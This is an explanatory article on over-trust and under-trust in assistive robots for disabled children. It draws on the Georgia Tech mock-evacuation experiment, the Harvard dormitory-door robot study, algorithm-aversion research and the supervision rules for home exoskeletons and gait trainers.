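# Over-trust in assistive robots and reduced human supervision

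## What over-trust means and which devices are involved

Over-trust in a robot is trust that exceeds what the robot can do, so that a person accepts a risk they would otherwise refuse. Researchers first studied it in pilots and factory workers. Assistive robots for disabled children complicate the problem because often an adult trusts the robot while a child bears the risk.

A seven-year-old girl with cerebral palsy, a developmental disability that affects movement, might be at home, standing in a robotic exoskeleton a few metres from the top of the stairs. The exoskeleton is a powered frame worn on the body that moves or supports the limbs. Her father has gone into the next room to take a phone call. The device has worked without trouble for weeks, and he understandably thinks of it as what holds her up.

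The girl in the example is imaginary, but Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017) raised the same worry in *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*. They pointed out that a child who uses an exoskeleton in a hospital will presumably not climb stairs or cross uneven floors, whereas a child who takes it home may well do both. A clinic can also require a parent to stay in the room. Nobody can enforce that at home, and Borenstein and his colleagues thought it impractical to expect a parent to watch constantly. Whether the father in the example over-trusts the exoskeleton depends on what he believes about it, what it can do, and what his daughter would be doing without it.

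### Trust, reliance and over-trust

In a 2004 review of trust in automation that many later writers take as their starting point, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is acting on what a machine does or says. Researchers can observe reliance directly, but they have to ask people about their trust or infer it from behaviour, and that inference is less certain than it seems.

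*Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes a staged experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests, some of which meant damaging property or leaking information. The erratic behaviour lowered people's opinion of the robot's reliability and trustworthiness, but they still did most of what it asked. In another staged experiment, a mock emergency evacuation, people followed a robot guide even when it had already taken a wrong turn. Borenstein and colleagues report that many of them said afterwards that they must have trusted the robot, since they had followed it. They were inferring their trust from their behaviour, and the Salem result suggests that this inference can be wrong.

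Over-trust, for Lee and See, is "poor calibration in which trust exceeds system capabilities". Calibration here means the match between how far a person trusts a system and what the system can do. They had factory automation in mind, where over-trust may bring an assembly line to a halt but rarely puts the person who trusted the machine in danger. Robots can injure people. Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots*, therefore tied the definition to risk. On their account a person over-trusts a robot in either of these situations:

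- The person accepts a risk because they believe the robot can do something that it cannot. Parents let a child climb a jungle gym in an exoskeleton, expecting it to protect the child from a fall, when it has no such function.
- The person accepts too much risk because they expect the robot to reduce it. A patient overexerts herself because she feels that the device has repaired or replaced an ability she had lost.

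The examples are harder to separate than the definitions. The jungle-gym parents also expect the exoskeleton to reduce a risk, that of a fall. They differ from the overexerting patient in that they rely on a capability the device lacks, while she overestimates one it has. A plain warning might correct the parents, but the patient will probably be harder to persuade because she has felt the device help her.

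In a later formulation, which Aroyo and colleagues quote, the same three researchers break the error down differently, as underestimating how bad a failure would be, how likely the robot is to fail, or both. The father on the phone might know that the exoskeleton can topple but forget the stairs and expect only a bruise. Or he might recognize the danger of the stairs but think that the exoskeleton never topples.

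Several neighbouring terms describe other things that can go wrong between a person and a machine.

Complacency is checking an automated system too rarely because it usually works. Aroyo and colleagues treat it as a lapse of vigilance, and over-trust as something more active, in which the person believes the system can do things it can't. The father leaves the girl alone in either case, but he is complacent if he has stopped looking in because nothing has happened for weeks, and he over-trusts the exoskeleton if he wrongly believes it would stop by itself at the top of the stairs.

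Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system when other information contradicts it. The tablet that controls a device shows a normal session, the child is wincing, and the parent believes the tablet. (Aroyo and colleagues use the term more loosely, for thinking a technology more capable than it is, which makes it hard to tell apart from over-trust.)

Disuse, the opposite failure, means refusing or abandoning a machine that would have helped. It can happen for reasons other than distrust. One parent in a survey by Borenstein and colleagues doubted that her daughter would wear an exoskeleton at all, because of how it looks.

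Finally, perceived superiority is the belief that a robot or device knows more or performs better than a person or a simpler tool. People in the mock evacuation often said they followed the robot because they thought it knew more than they did. Such a belief can lead to over-trust, although it can also be true.

### Why reliance alone does not prove over-trust

Suppose a robot leads a child through her exercises and decides when she has had enough. In this invented example, the robot misses signs of exhaustion in one session out of twenty, and the child's mother, who is tired by the evening, misses them in one out of ten. If the mother leaves the decision entirely to the robot, the misses fall by half, so her reliance is not a mistake. If the error rates were reversed, the same behaviour would double the misses, and it would be over-trust if she relied on the robot because she thought it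 the better judge.

To judge whether a parent who followed a robot over-trusted it, an observer needs to know how reliable the robot is and how well the parent would have done without it. Aroyo and colleagues make a similar point about experiments in which people change their answers to agree with a robot. Agreeing may carry no risk, and may even be desirable when the robot has better or more recent information. They place such cases at the borderline of over-trust because a habit of agreeing could still develop into over-trust.

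Even with the favourable numbers, the mother can make a mistake. If she also watched the child, she and the robot together might catch nearly everything. If she wrongly concludes that the robot never misses anything and leaves the room, she removes that second check. Letting the robot decide was reasonable, but it didn't justify ending her own supervision. Supervision here means that an adult watches a child or a machine closely enough to step in before harm occurs.

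The alternative matters just as much with walking devices. *Robot-Assisted Gait Training with Trexo Home* (2023) followed 70 users of a robotic gait trainer at home and in the community. Their median age was seven, 83% had cerebral palsy, and 95% did not walk to get around. Without the machine, most of these children would hardly walk at all. The definition of over-trust does not cover a parent who knows that the machine could tip and judges that letting her daughter spend some time on her feet is worth the risk.

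### The kinds of device

The robots in this literature do quite different jobs, and over-trust has different consequences with each.

Exoskeletons strap to the body and use motors at the joints to move the limbs or assist them. Some are used for therapy and others for getting around. Robotic gait trainers are similar, but their motorised legs attach to a wheeled walking frame that steadies the child. The obvious danger with all of these devices is a fall.

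Exoskeletons had modest abilities when the warnings about over-trust appeared. In 2018, Borenstein and colleagues judged that the best ones could give only limited help with slow walking under controlled conditions. The fastest, the ReWalk Personal System, moved at 0.7 metres per second, about half of ordinary walking speed. Its makers advertised a stair function that they did not offer in the United States, and a rival, Ekso Bionics, warned users against sports and stair climbing. Some of this has since changed. Kardoudi (2026), in *FDA-cleared exoskeleton puts spinal-cord patients back on their feet*, describes Eve, a personal exoskeleton from the French company Wandercraft that balances itself and lets people with spinal cord injuries stand and walk indoors with their hands free. Whether a belief counts as over-trust therefore depends on the machine and the date. Believing that a personal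 exoskeleton would keep its wearer balanced was over-trust in 2018, but may be roughly right about Eve.

A robot therapy coach leads a patient through exercises or social tasks and may set their pace and length. It might be a small humanoid that demonstrates an arm movement and counts repetitions. It doesn't support the patient's weight, so the more likely harms are strain or a session that continues after the patient is in distress.

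Social robots for autistic children overlap with robot coaches but aim at communication and play. Borenstein and colleagues list many, including KASPAR, which is the size of a young child and uses facial expressions and gestures to encourage autistic children to interact with other people. Researchers observed Keepon, a robot for playful interaction, for two years with 25 infants and toddlers who had autism, Down syndrome or other developmental disorders. A pilot study tested CosmoBot, a commercial robot for remote therapy, with three children with cerebral palsy. These studies were small and examined whether the robots engaged children, not whether adults trusted the robots too much.

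Home health robots monitor patients or assist them. A monitoring robot can check vital signs for days at a time and detect whether a patient is awake or has taken a medicine, which is more than a human carer can keep up. If a family over-trusts a monitoring robot, the harm will probably come from a problem that nobody noticed.

### What families can obtain in late 2026

Walking devices have the most visible home market. The newest children's model is Explorer MB, a personal-use exoskeleton from the Spanish company Marsi Bionics. CSIC's *La investigación y la financiación pública impulsan un revolucionario exoesqueleto infantil* (2025) presented its prototype as suitable for the home and outdoors. The company's earlier ATLAS 2030 was the first wearable gait exoskeleton for children on the European market, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. CDTI, Spain's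 public innovation agency, describes that model as exclusively for clinical use.

By September 2026 Explorer MB had its CE mark, which allows its sale in Europe, and a price of 49,900 euros, according to Europa Press' *MicroBank y Marsi Bionics se alían para facilitar a las familias* (2026). The lender MicroBank agreed to offer families up to 3 million euros a year in loans for purchase and maintenance, enough for about sixty devices if all of it went on purchases. Qué!'s *El exoesqueleto pediátrico Explorer MB logra el permiso europeo* (2026) adds that children may use it at school as well as at home, and that nine children have tried it, which is very few for learning how families behave around a machine. The stated aim is for children to explore their surroundings and take part in everyday activities, so they will use it well beyond the level floor of a clinic. The loan announcement does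 not mention supervision, which is unsurprising, and the device's instructions matter more.

The Trexo, a Canadian gait trainer, consists of two robotic legs on a wheeled walker, with motors at the hip and knee. An adult sets the gait and speed on a tablet. MDA's *Trexo Robotics Releases Trexo Home Walking Aid for Children* (2019) distinguishes the Trexo Plus, for clinics, from the Trexo Home, for use elsewhere. Trexo Robotics' *Trexo Plus User Manual* is unusually explicit about supervision. It requires a supervisor whom the company has trained and certified, and who stays within three metres of the child and within reach of the means to stop the device at all times. The supervisor must know how the child shows pain, fatigue and distress, and must stop the device when those signs appear. The company limits use to two one-hour sessions a day and forbids it near stairwells and on slopes, grass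 and carpet. The supervisor also has to turn the device, because it cannot turn by itself.

If the girl at the top of the stairs were in a Trexo Plus, her father would be breaking at least two of these rules. The rules for the family model may differ, though the name Trexo Home appears in several headings in the Plus manual.

Promotional writing has a different tone. Rifton, which makes the walker, publishes an account of an early user who improved so much that "she could practically race up stairs". The passage is about children learning to walk without the device after regular practice in it, but a hurried parent could easily miss that.

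Evidence of home use is patchier for devices other than these two. Exoskeleton Report's *Bambini Mini* lists a powered gait trainer for ages two to seven as suitable for hospital, outpatient and home settings, but this does not establish that families can buy one. In Britain, a seven-year-old was the first to try the Agilik, a £72,000 powered leg orthosis, at home; his parents told AbleHere that they would have to raise funds to buy it. Cyberdyne, a Japanese company, was already renting out its HAL exoskeleton and promoting it for children's home use when Borenstein and colleagues wrote in 2017. The Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago, has designed a study of the Biomotum exoskeleton in people aged 8 to 21 with cerebral palsy that compares supervised physical therapy with parent-led sessions, and so bears directly on what happens when no professional is present.

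Safety advice for a social robot can resemble the advice for an ordinary household appliance. The general precautions in LuxAI's *QTrobot Safety Guide* (2021) include unplugging the robot if it smokes or smells odd, making sure it cannot fall, and keeping candles away from it. For conditions the guide does not cover, LuxAI asks owners to use common sense and good judgment. When a robot talks to a child and leads her through a task, that judgment has to include deciding when to overrule the robot.

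## The view that families and clinicians trust these robots too much

Borenstein, Howard and Wagner doubt that adults will overrule a robot when they need to. Borenstein works on research ethics, and Howard and Wagner are roboticists who have tested whether people follow robots in emergencies. They argue that an adult who believes a robot knows best may stop doing the things that kept a child safe before the robot arrived. They do not argue that children's robots are inherently unsafe, or that the medical research behind them is poor.

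### The three worries

In their 2017 chapter, Borenstein and colleagues described three ways in which this could happen to parents.

Parents who think a robotic device is more trustworthy than a non-robotic one may monitor the treatment less closely. They would then take longer to notice a strap that rubs or a gait that is getting worse, and there might be nobody close enough to stop a fall.

Families and clinicians may also choose a robot over an equivalent or better option simply because they assume that a robot must be better. This can harm the child even if the robot never malfunctions, because the child takes on the risks of a motorised machine and benefits no more than from the alternative, and perhaps less.

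Finally, parents may let a robot therapy coach set their child's routine even when the child shows signs of distress, because they trust the robot more than themselves to decide when a session should end. The child might strain a muscle or learn that complaining does not help.

All of these worries involve people seeing robots as superior, but a person can show one of the behaviours without the others. A father who bought an exoskeleton for poor reasons might still watch it very closely, if only because it was expensive. Evidence that parents overrate robots when they choose a therapy would not show that they leave the room during it.

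The paper raises a similar worry about clinicians. It describes a hypothetical patient in a rehabilitation exoskeleton, programmed for twenty repetitions, who begins to express a fair amount of discomfort partway through. The physician might stop the session, or might assume that the program is right and let it continue. Physicians may also watch less closely if they believe that the system is monitoring the patient for them. Physicians have the training and authority to stop a session, so if they defer to the machine, parents can hardly be expected to do better.

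Much of this is conjecture, suitably worded as what parents "may" do. The paper reports no observations of parents deferring to a therapy robot. Apart from a survey of parents, its argument rests mainly on other kinds of automation. American accident investigators concluded that overreliance on automation played an important role in the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco. Drivers have followed satellite navigation into lakes and off cliffs. Clinicians using automated systems have overlooked certain cancers. These cases show that trained and otherwise sensible people can defer to a machine with serious consequences. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody collects the cases in which drivers ignored a bad instruction.

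### Why people might trust a robot too much

Some proposed causes of over-trust lie in the family's situation. Parents may be too emotionally invested in a device as a potential cure to assess its risks, or too preoccupied to examine its limitations. Hope probably matters most when a family chooses a therapy. Preoccupation is more likely to matter in later sessions, when a tired parent with other children to look after may supervise less closely, even if her expectations were realistic at the start.

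Young children readily credit a robot with abilities it lacks, because they have little experience of robots and much of it comes from television and the internet. They are also less able to reason about the hazards of a complicated device. Teenagers may understand the hazards and still push the robot too far, because they are at a risk-seeking age. A parent might count on the child to speak up when something is wrong, but a child who thinks the robot can't fail may not do so.

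Humanlike design can add to the problem. Movable eyes and a human-sounding voice encourage a child to think of the robot as something like a person and to expect it to look after her. Aroyo and colleagues likewise think that a humanlike robot invites a different kind of trust than a robot arm in a car factory does.

On this point, Borenstein and his colleagues cite *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), in which Robinette, Howard and Wagner put 319 people through a simulated office evacuation with a robot that had made a mistake. The robot then apologised, promised to do better or gave a further reason to follow it. Each of these could restore trust if it came when the robot next asked people to follow it, but not if it came straight after the mistake. This took very little human likeness, since the apologies were only messages on a computer screen. If text is enough to restore trust,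 leaving the eyes off a therapy robot will not solve the problem of over-trust.

Two more causes apply to almost any machine. Positivity bias is a default of trusting something in the absence of information that would justify it. Steady reliability has a similar effect, because people who use a consistent, predictable system come to discount the chance that it will fail. A treatment routine that demands little conscious effort may make matters worse, since users can get through it without thinking about the risk. (The remedies the authors propose, from warning lights to robots that sometimes fail on purpose, mostly aim to keep people thinking.)

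Reliability cannot explain the mock evacuation, the best-known experiment in this literature, because the robot that people followed there had just performed badly.

### The evacuation experiment

Paul Robinette, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, ran the experiment with Howard, Wagner and two others, and they published it as *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). They staged an emergency with adult volunteers and did not involve children or a therapy robot.

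In the experiment described in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them that there would be an emergency. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. The robot was a customised Pioneer P3-AT, according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016). It had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it.

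Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* reports that the main experiment compared two groups of 13. For one group, the robot went efficiently to the conference room. For the other, it entered the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. Once the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was in the smoke, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The door the volunteer had entered through was marked with exit signs and was in another direction.

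All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected the mistakes to discourage people from following it. Robinette had thought they might have to prove the robot was trustworthy.

The result of 26 out of 26 counts only the people who left the conference room and had to choose a direction. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people began the main experiment. The researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and another two stayed in the room when the alarm sounded.

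The team then tried three variants on the remaining 16 volunteers to find a failure bad enough to stop people from following the robot. Wagner's slides list these as a broken robot, an immobilised robot (five people) and incorrect guidance (six people), which leaves five for the broken robot. Some volunteers saw the robot stop moving on the way to the conference room and heard an experimenter say it had broken down. With incorrect guidance, the robot made its error during the emergency, by pointing to a dark room with furniture in the way and no visible exit.

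In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that 37 of the study's 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions, and three left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, so 11 of the 16 in the variants did. Most of the six people the robot directed to the dark room did not leave the way they had come in. Only two people in the whole study stood and waited, so at least two of the six must have gone where the robot pointed.

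In 2018 Wagner, Borenstein and Howard gave a different figure, writing that 95% of participants had followed the robot or stood by it. That percentage seems to cover the variants as well as the main experiment. It also counts people who stood still, so it does not mean that 95% walked where the robot told them to. Counted the same way, Robinette's totals give 39 out of 42, or 93%. One more person would bring that to 95%, so the discrepancy is immaterial.

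Participants gave other reasons for following the robot besides its supposed knowledge. Some thought that it could not fail. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) notes that several mentioned the sign on its side, which lit up during the evacuation and made the robot seem official. The Georgia Tech team suggested that under time pressure the robot had become an "authority figure". Borenstein and his colleagues inferred that if people ignore signs of malfunction in a fire, parents may be inclined to defer to a robot about a child's well-being.

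### Did the volunteers make a mistake?

Following the robot may have been reasonable. In the main experiment it pointed to a real exit, and the smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had come in through. Someone in an unfamiliar building who sees smoke on the route she knows, and an emergency robot pointing elsewhere, has some reason to follow it. The evidence for over-trust is that 13 people had just learned that this robot was bad at navigating, and this made no visible difference to what they did. The dark room is better evidence because the robot's advice there was plainly wrong, but only six people took part in that test.

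Small numbers are less of a problem for the main result. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot they had just seen fail, a result of 13 followers out of 13 would occur only about once in eighteen tries. The proportion who follow in that situation is therefore probably high. But a small group of mostly young volunteers at a technical university cannot establish whether it would be high among other people or in other situations.

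The researchers themselves raised further doubts, which the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists: participants may have known they were in no real danger, trusted technology more because they were young, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. The researchers had also told them that the study was partly a test of the robot's ability to guide people, which could easily have made following it seem like part of the task. A volunteer in a university study can also reasonably assume that nobody will lead her into a fire, in which case she trusts the experimenters more than the robot.

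Wagner's slides partly support these doubts. Participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, although their confusion scores changed noticeably. Most missed the exit sign because they were focused on the robot, so they did not choose the robot over the sign. A parent could make the same error by watching a therapy robot's screen instead of the child, without overestimating the robot.

The timing of the errors also matters for therapy. Volunteers questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and its mistakes on the way to the conference room were over before the alarm sounded. A patient who winces at the twelfth repetition gives a warning just as someone must decide whether to continue. The imagined physician's situation is therefore more like that of the volunteers who faced the dark room, some of whom left, than that of the 13 who had watched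 the robot go in circles. A physician or parent also has far longer to think than the volunteers had, and knows much more about the patient than they knew about the building.

### Why virtual evacuations came out differently

Before the experiment in the building, the same researchers ran evacuations on computers and found the opposite: participants who had seen the robot make a mistake mostly chose not to follow it. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), participants navigated a virtual maze and chose whether to use a robot as a guide. Wagner's slides also describe a virtual office evacuation with 114 paid participants, whose average age was about 32. As in the later experiment in the building, a robot led each participant to a room, either efficiently or by a roundabout route, then an emergency began and the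 participant chose an exit.

Participants at a computer knew there was no fire, yet they abandoned the faulty robot. This is a problem for the idea that people followed the real robot merely because they did not believe in the fire, so something about being in the building must have made the difference.

*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that danger explains the result. People may trust a robot more when their own safety depends on it, and perhaps hand over some of the responsibility for the decision. The low realism scores fit this explanation poorly. Politeness and the wish to be a good participant fit better, since both are presumably stronger when a robot and an experimenter are physically present. The experiment did not separate these explanations, and they have different implications for families. Fear would rarely affect an ordinary therapy session, but politeness might well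 make a parent hesitate to interrupt one that a therapist had set up.

A later virtual experiment shows how much the surroundings matter. Participants met a robot that had or had not made an earlier mistake, and some of them also saw a crowd running the other way. Either a single robot led them all the way to the exit or a series of stationary robots pointed the way. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports these shares of people who followed:

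| What participants had seen | One robot led the way | Stationary robots pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | under 12% | 3% |

An earlier mistake by the leading robot reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points, so most still did. A crowd moving a different way reduced it by 30. People evidently use other information when they have it, and they give more weight to other people's behaviour than to the robot's record, but a parent alone at home with a therapy robot has no one else to watch. A robot can also persuade people to follow it. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that participants in a simulation were more likely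 to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd if it explained its directions.

### Later tests with real robots

Wagner's group has since returned to experiments in real buildings. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes one condition from a larger study that recruited 114 people. In that condition, a robot led each of 14 adults, aged 20 to 65, to a cubicle to read a paper. Four minutes after the participant sat down, the experimenters set off smoke alarms, and the robot gestured towards an exit that was unfamiliar to the participant and farther away than the entrance. Twelve of the 14 followed the robot.

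This widens the age range a little and confirms that most people will follow a robot during an alarm. It does not repeat the finding that made the 2016 experiment famous, because the robot made no earlier mistake in the procedure described. The two participants who did not follow the robot show that people do not always follow one, even when it has given them no reason to doubt it.

Other results are less favourable to the claim. Wagner's 2021 review mentions a test by Boukas and colleagues in which a robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees to follow its guidance. It was the only experiment he knew of outside his own group that tested a physical robot with human evacuees. He also writes that his group's attempts to confirm its simulation findings with physical experiments produced "mixed results".

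Few researchers have staged fake emergencies, partly because the method is difficult. Participants may panic if they find the emergency convincing, the data are doubtful if they don't, and news of the experiment spreads across a university campus within days. Much of the later work has therefore moved to simulations and virtual reality, although Nayyar and Wagner (2023), in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, warn that simulations may not produce the visceral response of a real emergency. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) also uses a virtual setting, but it examines how a group of robots should make way for people in a hotel corridor, not whether people obey a faulty guide.

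As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the central comparison in a real building, with a robot that participants have just watched fail. The closest later result is about health advice. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), many participants were still likely to follow a family healthcare robot when they suspected a malfunction. In a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner still maintained that people tend to over-trust robots and rely on them when they should not. He may be right, but the evidence that people ignore a robot's known failures in a physical emergency still comes largely from a few dozen volunteers at Georgia Tech.

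### The robot at the dormitory door

People in an experiment at Harvard did not know they were taking part, which avoids one weakness of the evacuation study. Serena Booth, then an undergraduate, put a small wheeled robot outside the locked doors of two student dormitories on evenings in March 2016. A hidden operator made it ask passers-by, "Would you let me in?" Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers follow them inside, and less than a week before the study, students were emailed a warning about thieves who got in that way.

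Booth and colleagues recorded 72 encounters with 108 people. Only 3 of 16 individuals let the plain robot in, compared with 10 of 14 groups. The researchers then disguised the robot as a delivery machine from an invented company, Robot Grub, with a box of cookies on top, and 16 of 21 individuals and 8 of 10 groups let it in. When the plain robot stood inside and asked to be let out, 4 of 10 individuals helped it. That is about twice the rate at which individuals let it in, but the numbers are too small to establish a difference.

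The most alarming result comes from the 15 encounters in which somebody mentioned, either at the door or in the interview afterwards, that the robot might be a bomb. People helped the robot in 13 of those encounters, compared with 29 of the other 57. The difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and some people may have thought of a bomb only when an interviewer asked about their concerns. Even so, Booth and her colleagues did not think participants were joking. They suggest that each person may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger, which is plausible in a building with a security guard.

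Whether this is over-trust depends partly on the definition. Booth and her colleagues counted every successful entry as over-trust. But one student let the robot in only to share the video on Snapchat, and the researchers acknowledge that others may have thought it rude to shut the door on it. People also hold doors for other people. In an American government test around 1999, undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The dormitory study had no human stranger for comparison, so it cannot show that students trusted the robot more than they would have trusted a person carrying cookies. It also tested only one model of robot at one university.

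Only 3 of 16 lone students let in the plain robot, which had no apparent purpose, and most walked past it. If people trusted robots by default, as positivity bias implies, more should have let it in. A believable errand made people more likely to admit the robot, and few checked whether the errand was genuine. Booth told Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, that it troubled her that only one person had considered whether the robot was authorised to enter.

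The lit sign on the Georgia Tech robot may have had a similar effect. Robinette wondered whether people would leave their babies with a robot whose sign called it a "child-care robot". A therapy robot usually has better credentials than a sign or a box of cookies, since a clinician may have recommended it and a regulator may have approved it for sale. Parents have good reason to give those credentials some weight, but neither the clinician nor the regulator can tell them whether the robot is working properly on a given day or whether their child has had enough of the session.

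## Two opposing views: too little trust, and badly arranged supervision

A family may also trust a robot too little and turn down one that would have helped their child. Andrew Keane Woods, a law professor at the University of Arizona, argues in *Robophobia* that this mistake is common and harmful. He uses "robophobia" to mean a bias against robots, algorithms and other nonhuman decision-makers. He writes that people tolerate enormous risk from one another but almost none from machines.

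Some researchers who study industrial accidents would disagree with both Woods and Borenstein. They think people watch a machine badly mainly because its designers and managers have given them a job that is hard to do well, whatever one believes about the machine.

### The case that people distrust machines

Woods's evidence from health care is mostly about diagnosis. In studies he cites, people were less willing to book a diagnostic appointment with a robot than with a human, and would pay significantly more for a human provider. They preferred the human even when researchers told them the robot was more effective. In a 2018 survey of over 2,000 patients by the consultancy Accenture, only 36% would consent to robot-assisted surgery. Doctors generally prefer their own intuition to statistical models, and people think less of doctors who consult a computer.

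In these examples, a machine takes over or shares a clinician's work. They are therefore more relevant to a robot therapy coach, which does part of a therapist's job, than to an exoskeleton, which moves a child's legs in a way no parent could keep up by hand for an hour.

Woods wants people to ask what the alternative is. A measles vaccine carries a small risk, but it is safer than leaving a child unvaccinated. Similarly, a parent should compare a therapy robot with the therapy the child would otherwise get, not with a robot that never fails. Alfred, one of Woods's invented characters, likes the warmth of human doctors, accepts that they succeed less often than robots, and takes his child to them too. The child then suffers from Alfred's distrust, just as a child in an exoskeleton may suffer from a parent's over-trust.

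The comparison needs good figures, and Woods does not always have them. He reports that Tesla cars using the company's semi-autonomous features have one crash every 3.34 million miles, against one every 492,000 miles for American cars in general. In a footnote he concedes that a comparison with new cars of similar value would be fairer, but he lacks the statistics. Anyone comparing home therapy robots with ordinary home therapy also lacks the statistics for a fair comparison.

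Woods would also accept some machines that perform worse than people today, provided they will soon perform better. That may be defensible for cars, since the whole public gains from the improvement, but it is much less attractive for a seven-year-old in therapy, who faces the risk now and may outgrow the device before the better version arrives.

He concedes that people sometimes favour machines too much, and he considers that bias no better than a bias against them. His dispute with Borenstein and colleagues is therefore about which error is more common and more harmful.

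### What people do after an algorithm errs

The best-known evidence for Woods's side comes from five forecasting experiments with nearly 2,400 people, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real past applicants had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

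One group of participants first went through 15 applicants and saw the model's errors. A second group saw its own errors, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped this stage. All participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. Each prediction within five percentiles of the correct value earned them one dollar.

In the admissions experiments, people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's. In two other experiments, where participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, people's errors were 90% to 97% larger. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This was true even of those who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster, although in one of the four experiments that made this comparison, the difference for this group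 could have been due to chance.

Seeing human mistakes had no such effect on people's willingness to bet on the human. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. People's confidence in their own forecasts did not change significantly after they saw their own errors, which were larger than the model's.

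This is the reverse of the mock evacuation, in which people followed a robot they had just seen fail. The forecasters were in no danger and received an exact score after every prediction. Parents rarely get such feedback, and if a robot coach ends a session five minutes too late, its screen won't show the error. Mistakes can put people off only if they notice them, and complacency develops when mistakes are rare or hidden. The same mother could therefore watch a gait trainer too little for months, then stop using it permanently after one frightening stumble.

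### When people prefer the algorithm's advice

People who have not seen an algorithm fail often prefer its advice to advice from other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people for an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise. Everyone in an experiment received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person's estimate moved towards the advice. Someone who guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, hears 163 and settles on 153 has moved halfway, a score of 0.5.

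| Task | Participants | Score when labelled as an algorithm's advice | Score when labelled as human advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whom a stranger would find attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guessing weight, with one other participant as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

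When a further 52 people could choose their adviser for the weight task, 39 chose the algorithm. Academics had not expected such a preference, however. The 119 surveyed, recruited largely through a mailing list for research on judgement and decision making, predicted on average that people would favour human advice in the attraction task.

Participants trusted the algorithm more than they trusted other people, which looks like perceived superiority, but they relied on its advice too little for this to be over-trust. In the first weight task, the advice was an average of 415 people's estimates and was off by only one pound, so participants would have done better to move their own estimates nearly all the way to it.

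The preference also weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm's advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. These findings are some evidence against the worry that parents will trust a robot more than themselves, but weaker evidence against the worry that they will choose a robot over another therapy, because the robot and the other therapy are both outside sources of help.

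Logg and colleagues point out that their results fit the earlier ones better than the papers' titles imply. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that, in the groups that had seen no forecasts, more people chose the algorithm than the human.

Two large reviews have since examined which tendency is stronger. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People favoured AI by 0.27 of a standard deviation when they thought it more capable than humans and did not think the task called for personal treatment. Otherwise, they favoured humans by 0.50 of a standard deviation. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people resist AI in areas such as therapy and medical diagnosis because they want someone who recognises their particular circumstances. Parents of a disabled child presumably want that too.

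Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed experiments on about 76,000 consumers and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years, so evidence from 2015 may overstate how much people distrust machines now.

The reviews have conflicting findings on robots. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that the preference for AI was stronger for robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots. Either finding could hold for a child's exoskeleton, so a general tendency to like or dislike AI is a poor guide to what a particular family will do with one.

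### Useful machines that go unused

Distrust would do the most harm where people would get very little therapy without a robot. Most of the children in the Trexo Home study would probably give up most of their walking if they stopped using the device.

Nobody appears to have established how many families abandon rehabilitation robots, or how often distrust is the reason. A device may go unused because it takes too long to fit, hurts or embarrasses the child, or has become too small. More trust would solve none of these problems. An unused exoskeleton therefore supports Woods only if the family gave up on it because they wrongly thought it dangerous or useless.

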